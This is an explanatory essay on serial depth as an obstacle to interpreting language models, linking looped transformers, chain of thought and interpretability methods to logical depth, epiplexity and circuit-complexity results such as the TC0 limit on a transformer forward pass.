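# Serial Depth as an Obstacle to Understanding AI Reasoning

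## How language models compute and what interpretability looks for

Serial depth, an idea from computational complexity theory, is the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. It limits how fast the computation can finish, because extra processors only speed up steps that can run at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. More processors would speed up a stack of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both took the same total work.

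The idea matters for understanding large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internals to explain how it produces its output. One familiar difficulty is that a large model stores a great deal of information across billions of numbers. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before may be a different kind of difficulty, which would remain even in a model that stored very little.

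### Parameters, layers and the forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons, which multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add the products and pass on a result. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which store what it has memorised. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results that the layers compute from a particular input, so they differ from input to input.

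Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings enter the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to without erasing what was there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares this stream to a shared memory. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position separately. The model then turns the final state of the stream into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

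A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and it produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a whole answer as one large circuit made of copies of the network, with the output of each copy connected to the inputs of later ones. Within each copy, a layer cannot start until the layer below it has finished. A pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel across the tokens of a long text, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take one after another.

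### Looping, writing and searching

Developers can get more serial steps out of a model by looping its layers, having it write a chain of thought, or searching over candidate answers.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Raschka's September 2026 article on the design gives two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping saves memory for weights, but each application still takes as much computation as a separate layer would. The intermediate results stay in the activations, where nobody can read them directly, and researchers call this kind of multi-step computation latent reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses an anonymous source's claim that OpenAI's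 Astra model uses looping.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input. Within a standard transformer's forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that written text is the only route by which a later layer's result can reach an earlier layer. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text at some point. The text then serves as working memory, and each further token adds another forward pass to the series.

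Search means generating candidate solutions, checking them and using the results to decide what to try next. In an example from Raschka, a model has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. In this example the model searches within its own chain of thought, but a separate program can also run the search, calling a model to propose and score candidates. Search adds serial depth only where a later candidate depends on the result of an earlier one. A hundred independent attempts followed by a vote take about a hundred times as much computation as one attempt but hardly lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

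### What mechanistic interpretability tries to produce

Developers design the training process, but they do not write the algorithm a network learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network's mechanisms when that knowledge lets them predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. In their account, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. If a test fails, they revise the parts or the proposals and try again.

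Five terms recur in this work.

- A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property out of a network's activations.
- **Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to see how the output changes.
- The **logit lens** applies the model's own output step to activations from partway through the computation, which gives the token the model would have produced had it stopped there.
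- A **circuit** is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a particular behaviour.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a small additional network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one recognisable concept.

Researchers need sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Rewriting activations this way loses information, sometimes a lot of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Probes can find information that the network never uses, so researchers have to use patching to test whether the information affects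 the output. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats both methods as steps toward finding the precise algorithm that connects an input to a behaviour.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) achieved that aim for a few simple behaviours in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and each edge is a single nonzero weight.

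The circuit first uses an early MLP layer to mark where the opening quotation mark is and record its kind. A later attention layer uses the marker to find that position and copies the recorded kind to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues froze the rest of the network at its average activations, but performance collapsed when they deleted the circuit's nodes. Interpreting a circuit like this took them about one researcher-day.

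### An eight-item cycle and a million facts

Closing a quotation takes few steps. A behaviour with the same modest need for stored information but a longer chain of steps is easy to construct. Take eight items and a permutation, which is a rule that sends each item to exactly one item and never sends two items to the same place:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
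| Leads to | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The items form a single cycle in which 1 leads to 4, then 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 5 and back to 1. To find where item 1 leads after five steps, a person looks up 1 and gets 4, looks up 4 and gets 6, and continues through 2 and 7 to the answer, item 3. The step rule, "look up the current item", is the same throughout. The sequence 4, 6, 2, 7, 3 is the trace of this run. With only this table, a person has to finish each lookup before starting the next, because each result is the next item to look up.

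Computer scientists call the general problem pointer chasing. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) defines it as finding *q*<sup>*k*</sup>(1), which means starting at 1 and applying an unknown function *q* a total of *k* times, where *q* maps a set of *n* items to itself. The table for *q* has *n* entries, and the straightforward method of applying *q* one step at a time takes *k* steps.

Looking up any fact in a table of a million unrelated facts, such as the employers of a million people, takes one step, and a description of how the lookup works would be short. Describing the contents takes much more space, because no entry helps anyone guess another. Roughly, the eight-item table takes 24 bits, three for each entry. If each of the million facts picks out one of a million possible answers, the large table takes about 20 million bits.

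*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) turns the cycle into an experiment with 16 items. Each prompt lists the links of a new cycle in shuffled order, and the model must name the item reached from a given start after a specified number of hops, from 1 to 15. Because the links are in the prompt, the model's parameters need to hold only a procedure for following them. Researchers know the correct item at each intermediate hop, so they can look for it inside the network.

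Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each intermediate item from the activations, and used the logit lens to see which item a looped model would output if it stopped early. They also patched in activations from a run on the same cycle with a different starting item. The model then finished the other run's walk and gave its answer. In two of three trained models, this happened every time once the patch came after the second of eight loops, and in the third, once it came after the sixth. The patched activations therefore encoded the walk's current state, and the rest of the computation used it.

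### Two axes

A network can answer a question that describes a long chain without following the whole chain. On the eight-item cycle, five steps forward from item 1 lead to item 3, but so do three steps backward, through 5 and 8. A network could also memorise the answer for each of the eight starting items at each distance from one to seven. It would then need 56 entries instead of 8, but could answer every question with one lookup. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table can replace any computation in this way, though its size grows exponentially with the size of the input. They exclude such tables from their measure of depth by limiting the size of the circuit.

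Trained networks do find shortcuts. In an early version of the experiments in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a looped model appeared to follow chains of 60 relations between entities, but activation patching showed that its answer depended mostly on the last few. The researchers then rebuilt their data so that each relation was a permutation of the entities, and the last few relations were no longer enough to determine the answer. Whether a behaviour counts as serial therefore depends on what the network does, not on how the task is worded.

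Subject to that caution, the amount of information a model stores and the number of serial steps it runs can vary separately. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small looped and ordinary models to memorise invented biographies. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers four times did not increase how much a model could store. At that rate, the table of a million facts would need around ten million parameters, whether or not the model was looped.

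Looping greatly improved scores on nested arithmetic problems, which the models had to solve without writing out their working. In the hardest setting, a two-layer model scored 7.5%, an ordinary model with twelve separate layers scored 34.8%, and a model that looped two layers six times scored 78.0%. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) likewise found that reusing layers improves a model's reasoning but barely changes how much knowledge it can store.

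Behaviours can then be arranged by how much stored information they use and how many dependent steps they take:

| | Shallow | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| **Information-poor** | Closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it | Following the eight-item cycle one lookup at a time |
| **Information-rich** | Recalling one of a million unrelated facts | Following a long chain of relations through a large body of memorised facts |

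A frontier model differs from a small network in both the size of its table and the number of dependent steps, so it is hard to tell how much each makes the model harder to explain. Comparing networks within the top row is cleaner because the table stays small and only the number of dependent steps grows.

The eight-item cycle is of limited use for that comparison because it returns to the start every eight steps. Other rules of the same size, such as Rule 110, can take the comparison further. Rule 110 applies to a row of cells, each on or off, and uses a table of eight entries to set each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that it can carry out any computation a computer can. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can work out a distant row without simulating the rows before it. Their argument assumes, as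 most complexity theorists do, that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps cannot be greatly sped up by parallel processing.

Suppose researchers found a network that ran such a rule a million times. They could describe it completely in a few lines by stating the rule and the number of repetitions, just as they could if it ran only five times. But to learn what the network would output, they would still have to run the million steps or find a shortcut. The question is whether the extra steps make the network harder to explain or only slower to simulate.

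## Information content and logical depth

A network that runs Rule 110 a million times has a short description and a long running time. Algorithmic information theory measures both. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and logical depth is the time a short program takes to produce it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

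K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer, *p* is a program and |*p*| is its length in bits. A string that repeats 01 half a million times has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. It has no pattern that would allow a shorter program, so the shortest program has to contain the record itself.

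Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*c*</sup> programs are shorter than *n* − *c* bits, so fewer than one in 2<sup>*c*</sup> of the strings of length *n* can have such a program. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

A different choice of computer changes K(*x*) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. No algorithm can calculate K(*x*) for every string. The length of any program that prints *x* is an upper limit on K(*x*), but ruling out every shorter program would require knowing which of them eventually stop, and no general method can determine that. Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition is still useful because it turns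 vague intuitions, such as "most strings have no pattern", into theorems.

### Bennett's logical depth

A sequence of coin tosses has higher Kolmogorov complexity than any organised object of the same length. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988 as a better measure of organisation. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett treats each program that prints a string *x* as a hypothesis about how *x* arose. The shortest program is the most plausible hypothesis, because any extra bits in a longer one are arbitrary assumptions. The shortest program's running time is then the number of steps in the most plausible history of *x*.

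The running time of the shortest program would be a fragile measure of depth. Suppose the shortest program for some string has 500 bits and runs for a billion years, while a 503-bit program prints the same string in a second. A three-bit difference in length is very weak evidence that the string has a billion-year history. But if programs of any length counted, every string would be shallow, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it.

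Bennett therefore added a second number, the significance *s*. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits. If *s* is 20, fewer than about one in a million programs of any given length are that compressible.

Other authors use slightly different definitions. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, compare a program with the shortest program for *x*, and not with the compressed form of the program itself:

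depth<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*) = min { time(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ K(*x*) + *s* }

A string's logical depth is the fastest running time among programs that produce it and are at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program. Another version gives every program that produces the string a weight that halves with each extra bit. Depth is then the time by which the programs that have finished make up a fraction 2<sup>−*s*</sup> of the total weight. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, proved that the two versions stay close.

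They also found that the significance parameter does not make depth fully stable. For some strings, one extra bit of significance lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. A string therefore has a depth for each value of *s*, and reporting only one can mislead.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved the slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast process that makes random choices can do so only with low probability.

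The deterministic case follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose a short, fast program *f* turns *x* into *y*, and *y* is deep. Any fast program for *x*, followed by *f*, prints *y* quickly. Because *y* is deep, this combined program must be compressible by *s* bits. Since *f* is short, it can account for only a little of that saving, so the rest must come from the program for *x*. Every fast program for *x* is therefore compressible by nearly *s* bits, so *x* was already deep.

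Bennett illustrates the slow-growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium added to the flask soon fills it with copies of itself, but the culture is hardly deeper than the first cell, which already carried the results of a long evolution. Under the law, the nutrient could not become a bacterial culture that quickly without the first cell, except by an extremely unlikely accident.

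### Five test strings

The table gives both measures for five strings. Printing a string takes at least one step per bit, so a "low" depth is little more than the time needed to write the string out.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Low |
| 01 repeated half a million times | Very low | Low |
| The first million digits of pi | Very low | Modest |
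| A row of 1,000 cells after a million steps of a simple rule | Low | High, if no shortcut exists |
| A table of a million unrelated facts | About 20 million bits | Low |

The digits of pi are a borderline case of logical depth. The abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), lists them alongside the human body as objects that contain evidence of a nontrivial history. But the best methods for computing pi take only modestly more steps than the number of digits they produce, and Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues count all efficiently computable strings as shallow.

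A program that computes the row of cells needs eight bits for the rule, about 20 bits for the number of steps, a few more for a simple starting row, and a fixed amount of code to run the simulation. Printing the row directly takes 1,000 bits. If the simulation code is short and no program of intermediate length is much faster, the row is deep, because the simulation has to update 1,000 cells a million times.

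However, more steps do not always add depth. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a reversible rule that runs for a random time comparable to the number of possible states. A row of 1,000 cells has 2<sup>1000</sup> states, so specifying the number of steps takes about 1,000 bits. A program that reproduces the row by running the rule is then no shorter than one that prints the row directly, so the row is shallow again despite its long history.

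A lookup table can also be deep. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues describe a table that records whether each program shorter than *n* bits eventually stops. The table has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 entries but a complexity of only about *n* bits, because a program can rebuild it from the number of programs that stop. It runs all the programs until that many have finished, which takes a time that grows faster than any computable function of *n*.

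Information and depth can therefore vary independently. The repeated pattern is low in both, the coin tosses are high in information but low in depth, and the table of stopping programs has little information but enormous depth. Attaching a million coin tosses to a deep string adds information but, as Bennett notes, hardly changes its depth, so the result is high in both.

### Total steps and serial steps

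Logical depth counts the steps of a machine that performs one operation at a time, while serial depth counts only the longest chain of dependent steps. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta illustrates the difference with addition. One processor needs *N* − 1 additions to sum *N* numbers. With *N*/2 processors, all the pairs can be added at once, then the results can be added in pairs by half as many processors, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million numbers.

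Logical depth and serial depth can differ widely, as two computations with simple cellular rules show. One runs a single row of 1,000 cells for a billion steps. The other runs a million separate rows of 1,000 cells for a thousand steps each, starting each row from a different simple pattern. Both make a trillion cell updates, so if neither has a shortcut, their outputs have about the same logical depth. But the first has a chain of a billion dependent steps, while the longest chain in the second is only a thousand.

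Machta proposed measuring a system's history by the number of parallel steps needed to simulate it, a measure closely related to circuit depth. In a rough comparison of the Sun with life on Earth, Machta estimates computational work by multiplying each system's mass by the time a simulation would have to cover. Simulating the Sun takes about ten million times as much work. But the Sun's hot gas loses traces of its past within perhaps a million years, while living things preserve accidents from billions of years ago, so life is about a thousand times deeper when measured by the length of the history alone. Combining two independent systems adds their work, but the parallel depth of the combined system is only the greater of their two depths.

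This measure needs a limit on the number of processors. Machta lets the number grow as a power of the problem's size but not exponentially. With exponentially many processors, a machine could try every possibility at once, and any problem that one processor can solve in reasonable time would take only a constant number of steps.

Some processes only look serial. In the Bak–Sneppen model, a simple model of evolution, the least fit species and its neighbours are repeatedly replaced by species with random fitness. Machta and Li, in *Parallel dynamics and computational complexity of the Bak-Sneppen model*, showed that a parallel computer can generate a history of the model in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the history's length. Their paper and *The Computational Complexity of Generating Random Fractals* both use "logical depth" to mean this kind of parallel time, which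 differs from Bennett's meaning.

High serial depth implies high logical depth, because a computation with a long chain of dependent steps must also take many steps in total. The reverse does not hold, so even a proof that a network's output is logically deep would not show whether the steps had to happen one after another.

### Related measures

Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within a time limit *t*. As the limit rises, this length falls towards K(*x*). In the simpler definition above, logical depth is the smallest *t* at which this length is within *s* bits of K(*x*). For the row of 1,000 cells, time-bounded complexity stays near 1,000 bits under a short limit and drops once the limit allows the full simulation, again assuming no shortcut.

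Sophistication measures, in bits, the structured part of a string *x*. The definition splits a description of *x* into a program *p*, which must halt on every input, and data *d*, which *p* turns into *x*. Sophistication is the length of the shortest *p* among all such pairs whose total length is within a set allowance of the Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*). A string of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because *p* only has to copy *d*.

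Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced effective complexity, which uses a probability distribution in place of the program. Effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of a distribution for which *x* is typical and whose description length and entropy add up to nearly K(*x*). Antunes and colleagues report that it differs from sophistication only by logarithmic amounts.

They also proved that sophistication and logical depth nearly coincide once depth is converted from steps into bits. The conversion replaces a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. But a very short program can count to a billion or to a billion billion, so all practical running times convert to almost the same number of bits. The theorem therefore does not make sophistication a useful stand-in for the number of steps in a practical computation.

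### Depth and observers with limited time

An observer with unlimited time could find the short program behind a deep string and run it. One with less time may have to treat the same string as new information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned this idea into a pair of measures. They consider a random source of data *X* and all programs that can generate such data, and calculate its probability, within a time limit *T*. The best program *P*\* is the one that minimises

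|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data. For *P*\*, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, which measures the structure available to the observer, and the second time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

Their clearest theoretical example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. To an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. But the output is not logically deep, because the generator is short and fast. It looks random because the observer doesn't have the seed, and anyone who has both the seed and the generator can reproduce it by running the generator.

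The experiments with cellular rules come closer to the problem of depth because the model is given the starting row. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and estimated epiplexity from how far and how slowly the prediction error fell during training. They tried three rules, each a table of eight entries. For Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted the row almost perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. For Rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the models made no progress, and the output counted as pure entropy. For Rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, the error fell slowly and epiplexity was high.

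In another experiment, a model did learn to predict Rule 30 after only 8 steps. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of depth, but the result does show that such models could learn the rule.

Finzi and colleagues also used Rule 54 to compare a model that predicted the final row directly with one that produced the intermediate rows in turn. They call the second model "looped", although writing out each state also resembles a chain of thought. The direct model did better at low computing budgets. Its epiplexity rose as the budget grew, which they attribute to the model learning more about patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the looped model suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the looped model had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

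### Does depth become size?

These results partly support the idea that, for an interpreter with limited time, depth is just another form of size. An interpreter who knows Rule 54 but lacks the time to run it still needs a catalogue of its moving patterns and their collisions, which is much longer than the eight-bit rule itself.

Additional steps do not add bits at a fixed rate. The three rules had tables of the same size and ran for the same number of steps, yet one produced output that was easy to predict, one produced apparent noise, and one produced a lot of structure. For Rule 30, a longer description did not help the models at all.

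Increasing the observer's computing budget also separates the two kinds of size. An observer who can run Rule 54 no longer needs the catalogue for it, but a table of a million unrelated facts takes 20 million bits on any budget. This test may be hard to apply to natural data. Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure in such data, because the budget needed to run a much simpler program instead is out of reach.

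Interpretability researchers also have a trained network's weights, not just its outputs, and can run the network on any input they choose. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply if the observer receives the simulator's code. Researchers still have to find a compact step rule in the network's weights, but they do not have to infer it from outputs alone. Serial depth forces them to use a larger model only where they need to predict a result without running the steps.

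### Applying the measures to neural networks

Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth apply to strings, not to the functions that neural networks compute, and a single answer is usually too short a string for either measure to be useful. Antunes, Souto and colleagues show that a string's depth falls to roughly the time needed to print it once the significance level reaches the number of bits that compression can save. An answer to the eight-item cycle takes three bits, so it cannot be significantly deep, however many lookups produced it.

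The table of a network's answers to every possible input is a longer string, but its logical depth sums the steps for all the inputs, even though those runs are independent. One could instead measure the logical depth of the weights. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe but whose trained weights take up megabytes. The training program itself might be a nearly shortest program for producing such weights, and its running time would measure the length of training rather than the number of steps the network takes to choose a move.

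The measures also give no reliable absolute figures for a particular network. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that changing the reference computer shifts Kolmogorov complexity by an added constant but can multiply logical depth. For an object as small as the 24-bit table of the eight-item cycle, the constant could easily exceed the complexity. Bennett adds that proving that a string is deep takes exponential effort and that proving that one is shallow is impossible. Researchers can show only that there is a description of a certain length or a method with a certain number of steps.

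The standard definitions cover only deterministic machines, as Wolpert and Scharnhorst (2024) point out in *Stochastic Process Turing Machines*, but language models usually sample each token at random from the probabilities they compute. The definitions can still apply to the computation of those probabilities, or to a whole answer if the random numbers count as part of the input.

The slow growth law carries over to neural networks, at least as a guide to where the computation took place. If a small, fast network can output a long and logically deep table of results, its weights or its input must already be deep. Training can supply that depth, since it may run for far more steps than a forward pass and can leave memorised answers or a shortcut in the weights.

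## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Circuit depth, unlike logical depth, measures only the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, so it suits the layered structure of a neural network. Computer scientists have used it to work out what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass, and how much more it can compute by looping its layers or writing out its steps.

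### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that work on bits, with no loops in its wiring. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate takes the same time and starts as soon as its inputs are ready, the circuit's running time is proportional to its depth.

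A circuit's depth depends on how many inputs each gate may have. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven two-input AND gates arranged in three levels, but a single eight-input gate does it in one level.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Complexity theorists usually let the size grow as a power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>, which they call polynomial size. They also usually require a simple procedure that generates the circuit for each length. They then sort problems by the depth and the kinds of gate they need:

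| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC<sup>0</sup> | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | The same, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC<sup>1</sup> | Depth proportional to log *n*, with gates of at most two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |
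| P | Any algorithm that takes polynomial time on one processor | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

Constant depth means that the circuit for a billion bits is no deeper than the circuit for ten. Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is larger than AC<sup>0</sup> by showing that AC<sup>0</sup> circuits cannot compute a majority, but nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), notes that constant-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates might be able to solve every problem in P, though most theorists believe they cannot.

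### Why a forward pass falls in TC<sup>0</sup>

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass. They assumed that the network stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is now the length of the text in tokens. For a text of a million tokens, that is some multiple of 20 bits.

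The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and then joins the circuits together:

1. A circuit looks up the embedding of each token. It can do this for all tokens at once.
2. For each pair of positions, a circuit computes an attention score by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. There are at most *n*<sup>2</sup> pairs, so this takes a polynomial number of gates.
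3. The circuit turns the scores into weights and uses them to average information from up to *n* positions. This is the step that needs MAJORITY gates, because AC<sup>0</sup> circuits cannot add up *n* numbers.
4. Another circuit carries out the MLP layer's multiplications and additions at each position separately.
5. If one layer takes a circuit of depth *c*, then *L* layers take a circuit of depth *cL*. Neither *c* nor *L* grows with the length of the text, so the total depth is constant.

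Conversely, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers of this kind can compute everything in TC<sup>0</sup> if their embeddings can grow polynomially with the length of the text.

What the network can compute depends on the assumed precision. If each number has a small, fixed number of bits however long the text is, the network can compute only what AC<sup>0</sup> circuits can, because it can no longer average over a long text. Li and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, a language model from Meta that accepts 4,096 tokens. Its 16-bit number format has no value between 256 and 258, so it cannot weight 257 tokens exactly equally. Transformers with unlimited precision could compute far more, but no hardware provides it.

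Earlier proofs of the TC<sup>0</sup> limit assumed that the network computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues showed that the limit still holds with this rounding for fixed-point numbers, but they did not settle whether it holds for floating-point numbers.

### Pointer doubling

Constant depth sounds like a severe limit on following a chain, but some chains have much faster parallel solutions than they appear to. The eight-item cycle is one of them. Starting from the table of single steps, eight processors can build tables for two steps and then for four:

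| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After two steps | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| After four steps | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

The processors can find where item 1 leads after five steps by splitting the five steps into one step followed by four. In round one, each of the eight processors builds one entry of the two-step row. For example, item 1 leads to item 4 and item 4 leads to item 6, so the entry for item 1 is 6. In the same round, a ninth processor takes one step from item 1 and reaches item 4. In round two, the eight processors apply the two-step row to itself to get the four-step row. In round three, the ninth processor looks up item 4 in the four-step row and finds item 3, the same answer that five separate lookups gave.

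Computer scientists call this method pointer doubling. It takes 18 lookups in total instead of five, but only three rounds. The advantage grows quickly with longer chains, since a thousand steps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A transformer could in principle do one round per attention layer. Each position would hold an item and a pointer to another position, and would replace its pointer with the one stored at that other position. Ten or so layers could then follow a chain of a thousand steps.

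Even faster methods exist for one map of fixed size. Because the eight-item cycle repeats, only the remainder after dividing the number of steps by eight matters. A thousand steps from item 1 lead back to item 1. Division is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so a circuit of constant depth can give the answer for any number of steps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, used a more general version of this point to analyse a rival to the transformer. A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state *h* by the rule

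*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *A*<sub>*i*</sub>*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *B*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> represents the current token and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> are matrices. Each state depends on the one before, so the model looks serial. But writing out the rule in full turns the final state into a sum with one term per token, and each term is a product of matrices. In the S4 model the matrix *A* is the same at every step, so the product is just a power of *A*. In Mamba it varies but has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute all the terms at once, and these models therefore face the same limit as transformers.

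### Tasks with no known shallow solution

The shortcut for the eight-item cycle fails when the rule changes from step to step. Suppose five balls are in a row, and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. To find where ball 5 ends up, a model has to compose a series of different permutations. Merrill and colleagues contrast this with a light switch, where the order of the flips doesn't matter and a circuit only has to check whether their number is odd or even.

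With five or more items, no fixed series of such counts can capture the effect of the permutations' order. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the task is then as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, because a simple translation turns every NC<sup>1</sup> problem into a list of permutations of five items. A constant-depth solution would therefore make TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> the same class. Merrill and colleagues showed that a list of chess moves can encode such permutations if it gives only the starting and final square of each move, so working out the final board position from such a list is at least as hard.

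Composing permutations still has a fairly fast parallel solution. Processors can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, as in Machta's example of adding numbers, and finish a list of a thousand in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, though slowly. The same is true of pointer doubling when the prompt supplies the map and longer prompts contain larger maps. That task is closely related to deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, which theorists also believe is outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

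Other tasks seem much harder to speed up with parallel processing. In iterated squaring, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*, and repeats this *n* times. Cryptographers conjecture that when *N* is the product of two large primes unknown to the solver, no practical number of processors can finish much faster than doing the *n* squarings one after another.

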